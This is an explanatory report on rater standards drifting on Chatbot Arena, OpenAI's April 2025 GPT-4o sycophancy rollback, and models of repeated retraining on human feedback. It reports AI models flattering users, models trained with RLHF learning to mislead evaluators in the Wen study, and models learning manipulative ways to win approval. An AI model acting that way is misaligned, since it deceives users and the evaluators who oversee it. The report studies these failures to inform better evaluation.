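A visitor to Arena types a prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models. She then chooses the first answer, chooses the second, declares a tie or rejects both as bad. The site reveals the models' names after she votes, and only these blind votes count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, write in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they asked for comparisons instead of marks because they found it difficult to set one grading scale for so many different people.

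The fourth button brings back an absolute judgement. To choose between A and B, a voter only has to compare them with each other. To reject both, she has to compare them with her own idea of an acceptable answer. Chen and colleagues write qA and qB for the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and r for the lowest quality she will accept. She votes "both are bad" if

max(qA, qB) < r

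and otherwise picks the better answer. Verdicts have become harsher, in this study, if the share of "both are bad" votes on the same two models has gone up. Some of these votes may express indecision, since Chiang and colleagues offered the button, along with "tie", to people who were unsure.

### The same models, judged more harshly

Across the whole site, voters were no more satisfied in August 2024 than in May 2023, even though the models had become much better. The share of "both are bad" votes rose slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%, while a model from the August 2024 battles would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

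To hold the models fixed, Chen and colleagues kept only votes between models whose versions don't change. These were dated snapshots, such as gpt-4-0613, and models with published weights, such as llama-2-70b-chat. They left out names like gemini-pro, which a company can point to a newer model. This gave them 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, to which they fitted the equation

chance of "both are bad" = the pair's own baseline + b × months since May 2023

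Because every pair has its own baseline, b depends only on how verdicts on the same two models changed over time. The researchers expected b to be positive, and it was 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Estimating each month separately puts rejections 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, so multiplying the monthly trend of 1.71 points by 15 months, which gives 26 points, overstates the rise. 92% of the votes were cast in 2024, and a typical vote concerned a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months, so the trend combines many short, overlapping records. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

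Voters might also have rejected more answers because of changes in the prompts, in the way companies ran the models, or in the website:

| Possible cause | What the researchers did | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Allowed for language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 points |
| Harder prompts | Kept only easy, single-turn English prompts | 1.30 points |
| Changed settings | Kept only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 points |
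| Redesigned voting page | Compared votes only between one page change and the next | 1.03 points |
| Surge in traffic | Dropped the last week | 1.56 points |

The prompts are the weakest point, because the voting log records labels for them but not their text. As people learn what chatbots can do, they may well set harder tasks in ways the labels miss. The researchers calculate that prompt features the labels miss would have to explain about twelve times as much of the variation in votes as the labels do before the trend could vanish. That is a large multiple, but the labels explain only 2% of the variation, so they may be a poor guide to what is missing.

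The last week also looks odd. On 7 August 2024, daily traffic jumped by almost a third, and the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 8.7 percentage points. Standards that rise with experience should rise more gradually, so an influx of new visitors or an unrecorded technical change seems more likely. The overall trend remains when that week is excluded.

### Stricter voters or stricter newcomers

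Turnover alone can also make a pool of raters harsher, because some raters are much stricter than others. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), two reviewers who scored the same batches of an AI interviewer's work differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and a change in the mix of reviewers flattened the trend in the raw scores.

Chen and colleagues expected individual voters to become stricter over time and later arrivals to be stricter from the start. To test the first idea, they gave each voter and each pair its own baseline, so that the trend reflected only changes within a voter. To test the second, they compared only the first recorded votes of people who arrived in different months.

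| Comparison | Rise per month | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Same voter over time | 1.90 points | 365,074 |
| Same voter, allowing for how often she had voted before | 1.50 points | 365,074 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 points | 11,642 |
| First votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points | 344,524 |

Both predictions held. Individual voters grow stricter partly with practice on the site, since people who had already voted at least ten times rejected more pairs than others did in the same month. Newcomers also became stricter despite having no recorded practice, so there must be another cause, perhaps their use of better chatbots.

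However, each "voter" in this log is an internet address. Many people at a university may share one address, so the people voting from it could change unnoticed. A regular voter who changes provider looks like a newcomer, so some of the strict newcomers may have been voting for a year. Shared addresses are probably among the busiest, though, and dropping the busiest 1% only reduced the same-voter figure from 1.90 to 1.83. Turnover therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole rise.

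The remaining prediction was that voters would not suddenly become stricter right after meeting a strong model. Chen and colleagues based it on adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge each new thing against a blend of everything similar they have experienced. One more strong answer should hardly affect that blend. They found no jump in strictness. When the better model in the previous battle was rated 100 points higher, the chance of rejecting the next pair changed by −0.11 points, with a standard error of 0.09.

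This result is compatible with the theory but gives it little support. Month by month, rejections rose by about 7.3 points for every 100-point improvement in the site's average model. If a voter's standard were the average of her last 200 battles, one battle with a model 100 points stronger would raise her rejections by less than 0.04 points, too little for this test to detect. The result would also have been null if exposure to good models had no effect.

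The cause is therefore uncertain. Model quality on Arena rose almost linearly over time, so any other influence that grew steadily over those months, such as weariness with words like "delve", would fit the data equally well. The researchers don't know which chatbots people used elsewhere. They also note that Arena's voters chose to take part and may not resemble the public, and that the data end in August 2024, well before today's models.

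### Absolute approval and relative rank

While rejections rose, voters' choices between answers stayed fairly stable. Chen and colleagues had predicted that the stronger model would keep winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. In 2024 that share showed no trend, and over more than seven months it can't have moved by more than about two points either way, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The prediction fit the first months of the study less well. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in 2023, though there were few votes then, and it only partly recovered.

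A rise in r makes more answers unacceptable but does not affect which of two answers is better. A change in which qualities count is more disruptive. Suppose model A scores 2 for style and 1 for accuracy, model B scores 1 for style and 2 for accuracy, and voters weigh the two qualities to get an overall score:

| Voters | Weights on style and accuracy | Lowest acceptable score | A | B | Verdict |
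|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | .6 and .4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | A is better |
| With a higher standard | .6 and .4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Both are bad |
| With other priorities | .4 and .6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | B is better |

Researchers who measure patients' health know both problems. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes someone who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, then has a far more painful kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. The paper calls this recalibration. It uses "reprioritisation" for a change in how much each part of life matters to a patient.

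Arena's stable results in 2024 suggest that voters recalibrated, but they don't rule out reprioritisation. The stronger model's share of the vote is an average over many pairs. If voters had begun to care more about accuracy, that model would have gained votes where its answer was more accurate and lost votes where its answer was better only in style, and the gains and losses could have cancelled out. Style does affect Arena's rankings. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a similar French site, describes an earlier analysis of Arena's votes in which adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking. That analysis could not determine whether voters' preference for style was a bias or a response to real quality.

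Recalibration alone can make two models look closer in the ratings, even though their order stays the same. Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as half a win for each model, as does rating code quoted in ehalit's forum thread *Human level representation?* Suppose the better of two models wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 64% of all votes pick a winner, the better model scores 61% and leads by about 75 Elo points. If voters become stricter and only 50% of votes pick a winner, it scores 58% and leads by about 58 points.

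A higher threshold for acceptable answers has little effect on the preference labels used in training, because they record choices between answers. It has more effect on labels that mark an answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and pooling those from 2023 and 2024 would mix two standards.

### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) examines whether experts' standards change over time. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas, then another set of seven some days or weeks later. A language model had produced six of the ideas in each set. The seventh summarised a real paper from close to the participant's field and appeared in both sets, which participants were not told in advance. They gave each idea an overall mark from 0 to 10 and rated eight qualities, such as originality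 and clarity.

The average mark for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, so the scientists became more lenient if they changed at all. A rise of that size could easily be chance (p = .12). The paper first reported a clearer rise of 0.61 points among 57 participants, after excluding three for very inconsistent answers. Its title overstates the result for all 63 participants.

Individual marks moved much more than the average. The paper estimates that one scientist's mark would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change wasn't noise. The weight participants gave each of the eight qualities did not change detectably.

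Even an uncertain drift can undermine a claim of progress. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned their system to the first set of ratings and used it to pick new ideas. The new picks scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the unchanged idea's score rose by more. After the researchers subtracted each person's drift, the change was −0.16 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuning may still have helped a little.

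The study can't show whether AI caused any of this, because everyone rated AI ideas in both rounds and no comparison group rated only human ones. Another 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas twice, and their scores rose by only 0.13 points, which could also be chance. This suggests that filling in the same form again doesn't make people much more generous, but those researchers had read AI ideas too.

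Adaptation-level theory could explain why the two studies found opposite trends. Arena's voters saw better and better answers, while the scientists read mostly AI ideas, which they rated well below the published ones, and may have come to appreciate a good idea more. This is only a guess, and the quality of the ideas read just before the repeated one had no clear effect on its score.

### A fault in the measure, or learning

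Whether rising standards are a fault depends partly on their cause. In Chen and colleagues' model, a voter may reject an old answer because she now demands more or because she looks more closely and sees flaws that were always there, and her vote is the same either way.

An annotator for *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) rated some pictures again after six months. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. Several ratings fell because the annotator now noticed errors, such as a cane used the wrong way or a guide dog without the usual signs of one, and for those pictures the later ratings were better.

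Experience can also loosen a standard. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine developers graded a model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Several wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes. But two who had insisted that everything extracted be a proper noun decided, after seeing more outputs, that most of it being proper nouns was enough. Their first rule may have been too rigid, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. If they lowered it to fit the model, training a model on their grades would do less to improve it.

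The paper calls this "criteria drift" and compares the developers to teachers who revise their marking scheme as they read more essays. The comparison supports the view that drift is a normal part of judging well. But teachers can re-mark the first essays, while Arena has no way to have its 2023 voters judge the same outputs again by their present standards. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) presents such changes as less worrying in ordinary users, who may need to see outputs to find out what they want, than in experts who had already set criteria based on their knowledge.

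Voters may also have become stricter without learning anything. In an experiment in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, participants who saw fewer clear symptoms began to count milder ones as illness, although the effect was small. Arena voters who rarely see terrible answers might likewise start to call mediocre ones bad, which would help explain why the site-wide share stayed near 20%. But according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, rarity more typically makes people report fewer cases, and the direction of the effect can depend on whether they get feedback on their answers.

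Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish some of these possibilities. People would use either stronger or weaker AI and then all rate the same saved answers, some with known flaws. If those who had used stronger AI rejected mainly the flawed answers, they would have learned to judge better, but if they rejected sound answers just as readily, they would only have become harder to please.

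Whether to remove the effect of voters' rising standards also depends on what the score is for. Vanier and colleagues use the term "response shift" for a change in ratings that isn't fully explained by a change in the thing being measured. A company that wants to know whether an update damaged its model should remove this effect, for instance by having voters judge frozen models alongside it. A company deciding whether to retire a two-year-old model should leave the effect in, because its customers are dissatisfied even if the model is as good as it ever was.

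## Training on user approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days, although users had approved of it. The update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied on their approval to test it.

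### How several small changes added up

OpenAI explained the episode twice. In late April, it wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May, it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company trains and tests its updates.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes what the model learns. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, among others, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".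 The clicks probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how changes that look harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose that the starting model writes flattering and plain answers equally often, that flattering ones earn 0.12 less reward, and that each of three changes raises their reward by 0.05. With a penalty k of 0.05, the results are:

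| Changes adopted | Reward for flattering answers, relative to plain ones | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.12 | 8% |
| One | −0.07 | 20% |
| Two | −0.02 | 40% |
| All three | +0.03 | 65% |

Engineers who tested each change alone would see 20% every time and have little reason to expect 65%. These numbers are invented. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals or the click rates, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

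It is also unclear how new this use of the data was. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But in its first account, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps only the direct use as a reward signal was new.

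### A trial that users liked

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. In such tests, the company compares thumbs-up rates, choices between paired answers and patterns of use.

Some of the experts who try out each new model by hand said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and according to OpenAI nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. It gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease and released the update.

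According to The Decoder, an AI news site reporting on a New York Times investigation, the version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management approved it anyway. If this is right, OpenAI's experts had identified the fault before launch more clearly than the company's own account suggests.

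OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. That night the company added instructions to curb this behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder notes that the older version also had problems with sycophancy.

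### Why approval could not reveal the fault

A live trial can catch some faults that training introduces. Meta's reward model strongly favoured version 12 of its social chatbot, but a trial showed that people engaged with that version less, so the reward model was wrong about what users liked. The people who tried the new GPT-4o, however, probably shared the taste for agreement recorded in OpenAI's thumbs data, so they approved of the change that training had made.

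For example, suppose that users give a thumbs-up to 80% of helpful answers and 60% of unhelpful ones, and that flattery adds 10 percentage points to either figure. A company then tries out two possible updates:

| Model | Helpful answers | Flattering answers | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 0% | 74% |
| Update that improves the answers | 90% | 0% | 78% |
| Update that flatters | 60% | 60% | 78% |

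Both updates get the same score in the trial, although one is more helpful than the old version and the other is less helpful. Enrolling more users would only make the 78% figure more precise. Counting how often users return would not distinguish the updates either if flattery also brings users back.

To tell the updates apart, the company needs a measure that does not depend on whether users are pleased. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) includes one such test in its evaluations, in which a model assesses the same piece of writing once when the user claims to like it and once when she claims to dislike it. A model that changes its verdict is flattering the user.

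Users helped expose the fault through a backlash after the launch. In a backlash, people describe their complaints and can show one another the worst answers, whereas the trial reduced users' reactions to averages, which can rise even if a minority is appalled.

### When raters cannot see the mistake

A user who enjoys flattery is getting something she wants, at least for the moment. Approval can also rise because raters mistake wrong answers for right ones, which exploits error in a stricter sense. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using small language models on two tasks with known correct answers.

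For the first task, 35 evaluators read a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers compared outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. Evaluators did not know which model had written an output, and earned more for correct judgments.

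The models for the first task were trained with a reward model based either on people's verdicts in a similar task or on votes from Arena. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem, a rule that imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and source of reward | Outputs that evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
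|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely improved. A developer who relied on the approval rates would have seen progress in all three cases, even though the evaluators in the first case were wrong more than half the time.

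The outputs had become harder to judge, and nothing suggests that the evaluators had changed their standards. The evaluators judged both models' outputs, had a financial incentive to answer correctly throughout, and saw each question only once. They also spent at least as much time on the later model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often.

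These models had about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and people with more time might have done better. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations with a similarly small model that training on user approval can teach a model harmful ways of earning that approval, even if only a few users reward them.

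### Flattery and the user's own judgement

OpenAI's accounts don't establish whether the update changed anyone's judgement. Users who already liked agreement could have produced the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Experiments on flattering AI address the question more directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two, and the version that *Science* published in March 2026 added a third.

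In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the Reddit users. In the other experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

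The table gives the estimated difference that a flattering AI made compared with a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
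| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Across the three experiments, participants with the flattering AI felt about 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right than the other participants, and they rated its replies 9 to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they also said they were 13% more likely to use it again, which fits the report about returning users in OpenAI's trial. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about half of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

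Labelling the replies as human or AI did not significantly change their influence, although participants rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, by contrast, people deferred about twice as often when they believed they were working with an AI. Perhaps a reply needs less authority to influence someone when it supports what they would like to believe.

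However, the experiments compared flattery with disapproval, had no neutral group, and asked participants how right they felt only after they had read the replies. The gap between the groups could therefore come from flattery raising confidence, disapproval lowering it, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

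Later experiments that did include a neutral or ordinary chatbot suggest that disapproval accounts for much of the gap. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Those in the AI groups discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. In a separate study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a flattering AI did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral one.

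Naveed and Fain's results suggest the same. They had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as the four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, and the others were told to put accuracy first, to be gently agreeable, or to agree almost regardless of the facts. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinion, but those who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their view than those who talked to the version without special instructions. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

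Extra flattery may add little because ordinary chatbots already flatter users so much. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In practice, a company may therefore be choosing between its usual, agreeable chatbot and a more critical one, which is close to the comparison Cheng and colleagues made.

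A chatbot can also strengthen a mistaken belief without praising the user or saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes what happens when a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's theory. Suppose a hidden rule allows all even numbers up to 100, but the user thinks it allows only multiples of four. An example such as 6 would prove her wrong, but the chatbot gives her only multiples of four. Each one is twice as likely under her theory as under the true rule, because 25 numbers fit her theory and 50 fit the rule. If she takes them for random examples of the rule, five of them should multiply her odds in favour of the wrong theory by 32.

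When people tried to discover a rule of this kind, 29.5% of those shown random examples succeeded, nearly five times the rate among those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm users' guesses.

All these studies concern people's beliefs about themselves or the world, but a rater feedback loop also requires a change in how people judge the next model. Ibrahim and colleagues found a hint of such a change. After three weeks, participants who used the flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their conversations with other people than those who used the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In another of the team's experiments, one conversation with a flattering AI led people to expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. If flattery raises what people expect from a conversation,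 a franker chatbot would be at a disadvantage with them, whether or not training gives models an incentive to shift preferences. This is a guess, because nobody in these studies went on to rate a different model.

### Whether slower feedback would help

OpenAI's first remedy was to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would work if people tired of flattery, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of that within three weeks. Participants rated the flattering AI as more helpful than the neutral one throughout, and felt increasingly understood by it. The team also let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The flattering style was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected from an even split. People who picked it mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred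 the challenging style were more likely to mention objective advice.

Time may help more when people find out what the advice led to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's judgement, such as those in which Claude confirmed a dubious belief, told the user who was right in a quarrel, or scripted messages to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

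Among users who appeared to have acted on what Claude told them, those who had adopted a moral verdict or sent a message that was not really their own gave ratings well below average. Those who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the classifier often recognised those cases by the regret users expressed, so users who rated the conversation before anything went wrong would not have been counted.

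Sharma and colleagues point out other limits. People who give ratings may not be typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Severe cases are also rare. In a broader sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common kind of severe case, in which Claude could badly distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

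Flagged conversations were a larger share of rated conversations in late 2025 than in late 2024. This may be because better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users give fewer thumbs-down ratings for broken code and conversations about their personal lives make up more of the ratings. Improving a model can therefore change what a company learns from its thumbs data, even if raters' tastes stay the same.

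The team also tested whether a reward model would favor such answers, as users apparently did. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts that invited distorting replies, then selected the ones that one of Anthropic's standard reward models scored highest. Selection made distorting answers neither much more nor much less common, so the reward model would not have corrected a chatbot that already gave them. It had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it didn't favor distorting answers.

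In its summary of the research, Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. It thinks further reductions are necessary but won't be enough, because users often ask for verdicts and scripts and accept them with little resistance. The company suggests studying patterns across a user's conversations, since its safeguards mostly work on one exchange at a time. It doesn't propose to stop using human feedback, which Sharma and colleagues say is still central to training.

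In its second account, OpenAI went beyond the promise to weigh user satisfaction over a longer period. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also committed to blocking a launch because of a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good, which would have stopped the April update if managers had trusted their experts.

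Keeping that commitment may mean accepting lower ratings. Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly dispute GPT-5.4-mini's answers to factual questions. Under this pressure, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet when separate groups of people talked to each version, the accuracy-first one received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and lower trust ratings than the ordinary one. The ordinary and most sycophantic versions received similar ratings despite the 51-point gap in accuracy. Participants had discussed policies or had help with their emails, so they never saw most of those factual errors. They may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its disagreement, in which case a company could recover some of the lost approval by making the model more tactful.

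## Two mathematical models of repeated retraining

The experiments with real raters cover at most one turn of the feedback loop. Mathematical models can show where many turns would lead under given assumptions, and two papers from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions. In one, a model retrained on judgements it has influenced still ends up reflecting the part of those judgements that it did not influence. In the other, the model produces more and more of one kind of output, and the raters come to want it.

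### Predictions that change what they predict

Both papers build on *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which opens with the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. The paper calls such predictions performative. A prediction can also make itself false, as when a navigation service sends everyone leaving a concert down the fastest road, which then jams (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). A reward model is performative if training on its scores produces answers that change how raters vote.

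Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data that appears after its release produces the same model. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the data is not too sensitive to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining can fail to converge.

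In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the restriction on the model's influence "patently false in practice", because people often act on thresholds. Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk of an illness is above 50%, and treatment cuts the true risk from 70% to 30%. No single prediction is stable in this case. If the model predicts 30%, nobody gets treatment and 70% fall ill. The retrained model predicts 70%, so everyone gets treatment and 30% fall ill, and the next retraining brings the prediction back to 30%.

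Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by choosing at random among several models. The clinic could switch between predictions just below and just above 50%, so that half the patients get treatment, half fall ill, and both predictions are about right for the combined data. Such a mixture always exists, and the paper gives a method for finding one with few model releases. The small number of releases matters because a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

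A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. In a survey also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes a case in which the usual methods for finding a stable model lead to the model with the highest error of all. A reward model could be stable because it predicts the votes well, even if its influence has made the votes worse.

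A model can also reduce its error by making people easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 60% plus 0.3 points for every point above 50% that the model announces, retraining leads to a forecast of 64.3%, which is correct. A forecast of 75% would raise the true chance to only 67.5%, but its average squared error would be lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't search for such forecasts, so a company would have to pursue this kind of influence deliberately.

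### A signal the model does not move

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining converges to when the model's influence is strong. He assumes that the average judgement of an item has two parts:

judgement = s + b · f

Here f is the current model's score for the item, b is the strength of the model's influence, and s is the stable signal, which does not depend on the model. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer, but watch time also depends on a video's quality. For a rater, s would be the judgement she would make without the model's influence.

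At each retraining, the company looks for a new score a that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(a − (s + b·f))² + L·a²

The first term is the squared distance from the average judgement, and the second is a penalty on large scores, which engineers call regularisation. (Random differences between individual judgements add a constant, which does not affect the choice of a.) Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(a − s − b·f) + 2L·a = 0, so the new score is:

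f(next) = (s + b·f) / (1 + L)

Retraining stops changing the score when f(next) equals f, which happens at:

f = s / (1 + L − b)

Every round multiplies the score's distance from this point by b/(1 + L). The distance therefore shrinks to zero if b lies between −(1 + L) and 1 + L, whatever the first model's scores were.

Take two answers with stable signals of 1 and 0.8, and suppose that the first model badly overrates the worse one. With b = 0.5 and no penalty, retraining corrects the order in four rounds:

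| Round | Score of better answer | Score of worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.81 |
| Limit | 2 | 1.6 |

The final scores are twice the stable signals, so they overstate how good both answers are, but their ranking is right.

If b is 3, the better answer's score goes from 0 to 1, 4, 13 and 40, and keeps growing. With a penalty of L = 5, it settles at 1/3, and each round halves the remaining distance. Engineers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty limits the model's influence on its own training data. Hardt shows that when only the ranking matters, rescaling all the scores to a fixed overall size after each round also works, provided b is positive and the same for every item.

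In his most striking example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on how the model ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. With repeated retraining, the model's score for the item still settles on its quality. In the formula, s is a tenth of the quality and b is 0.9, so the final score is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) times the quality, which equals the quality. But each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error takes 22 rounds, or almost two years for a company that retrains once a month.

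### From scores to votes

Hardt also derives the same update for models that predict the odds of a choice. The update therefore applies to a Bradley-Terry reward model, where s + b·f is now the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer over another. We can then see how b depends on the strength of RLHF.

Suppose again that the starting model writes bulleted and plain summaries equally often. If f is the difference in reward between them, the optimal chatbot has log-odds of f/k in favour of bullets, where k is the RLHF penalty. Suppose also that each unit of those log-odds adds c to the log-odds of a rater's vote for bullets, because raters get used to what they read. The influence b is then c/k. For raters who would vote 55 to 45 for bullets without any exposure, repeated retraining leads to these results:

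| Penalty k | Effect of exposure c | Influence b | Votes for bullets | Summaries with bullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | Rise towards 100% | Rise towards 100% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% | 56% |

Nobody has measured c, and raters' tastes may not respond in this simple way. But the calculation shows why even slightly impressionable raters can create a strong feedback loop when the penalty is weak.

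### When some items influence raters more

So far, the model has influenced judgements of every item equally. Raters might instead warm to a confident style as they see more of it but judge a careful style much as before. Hardt's formula still applies to each item separately, but the final ranking may no longer follow the stable signals:

| Item | s | b | Score with L = 0 | L = 1.2 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
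| Better | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.357 |
| Worse | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.333 |

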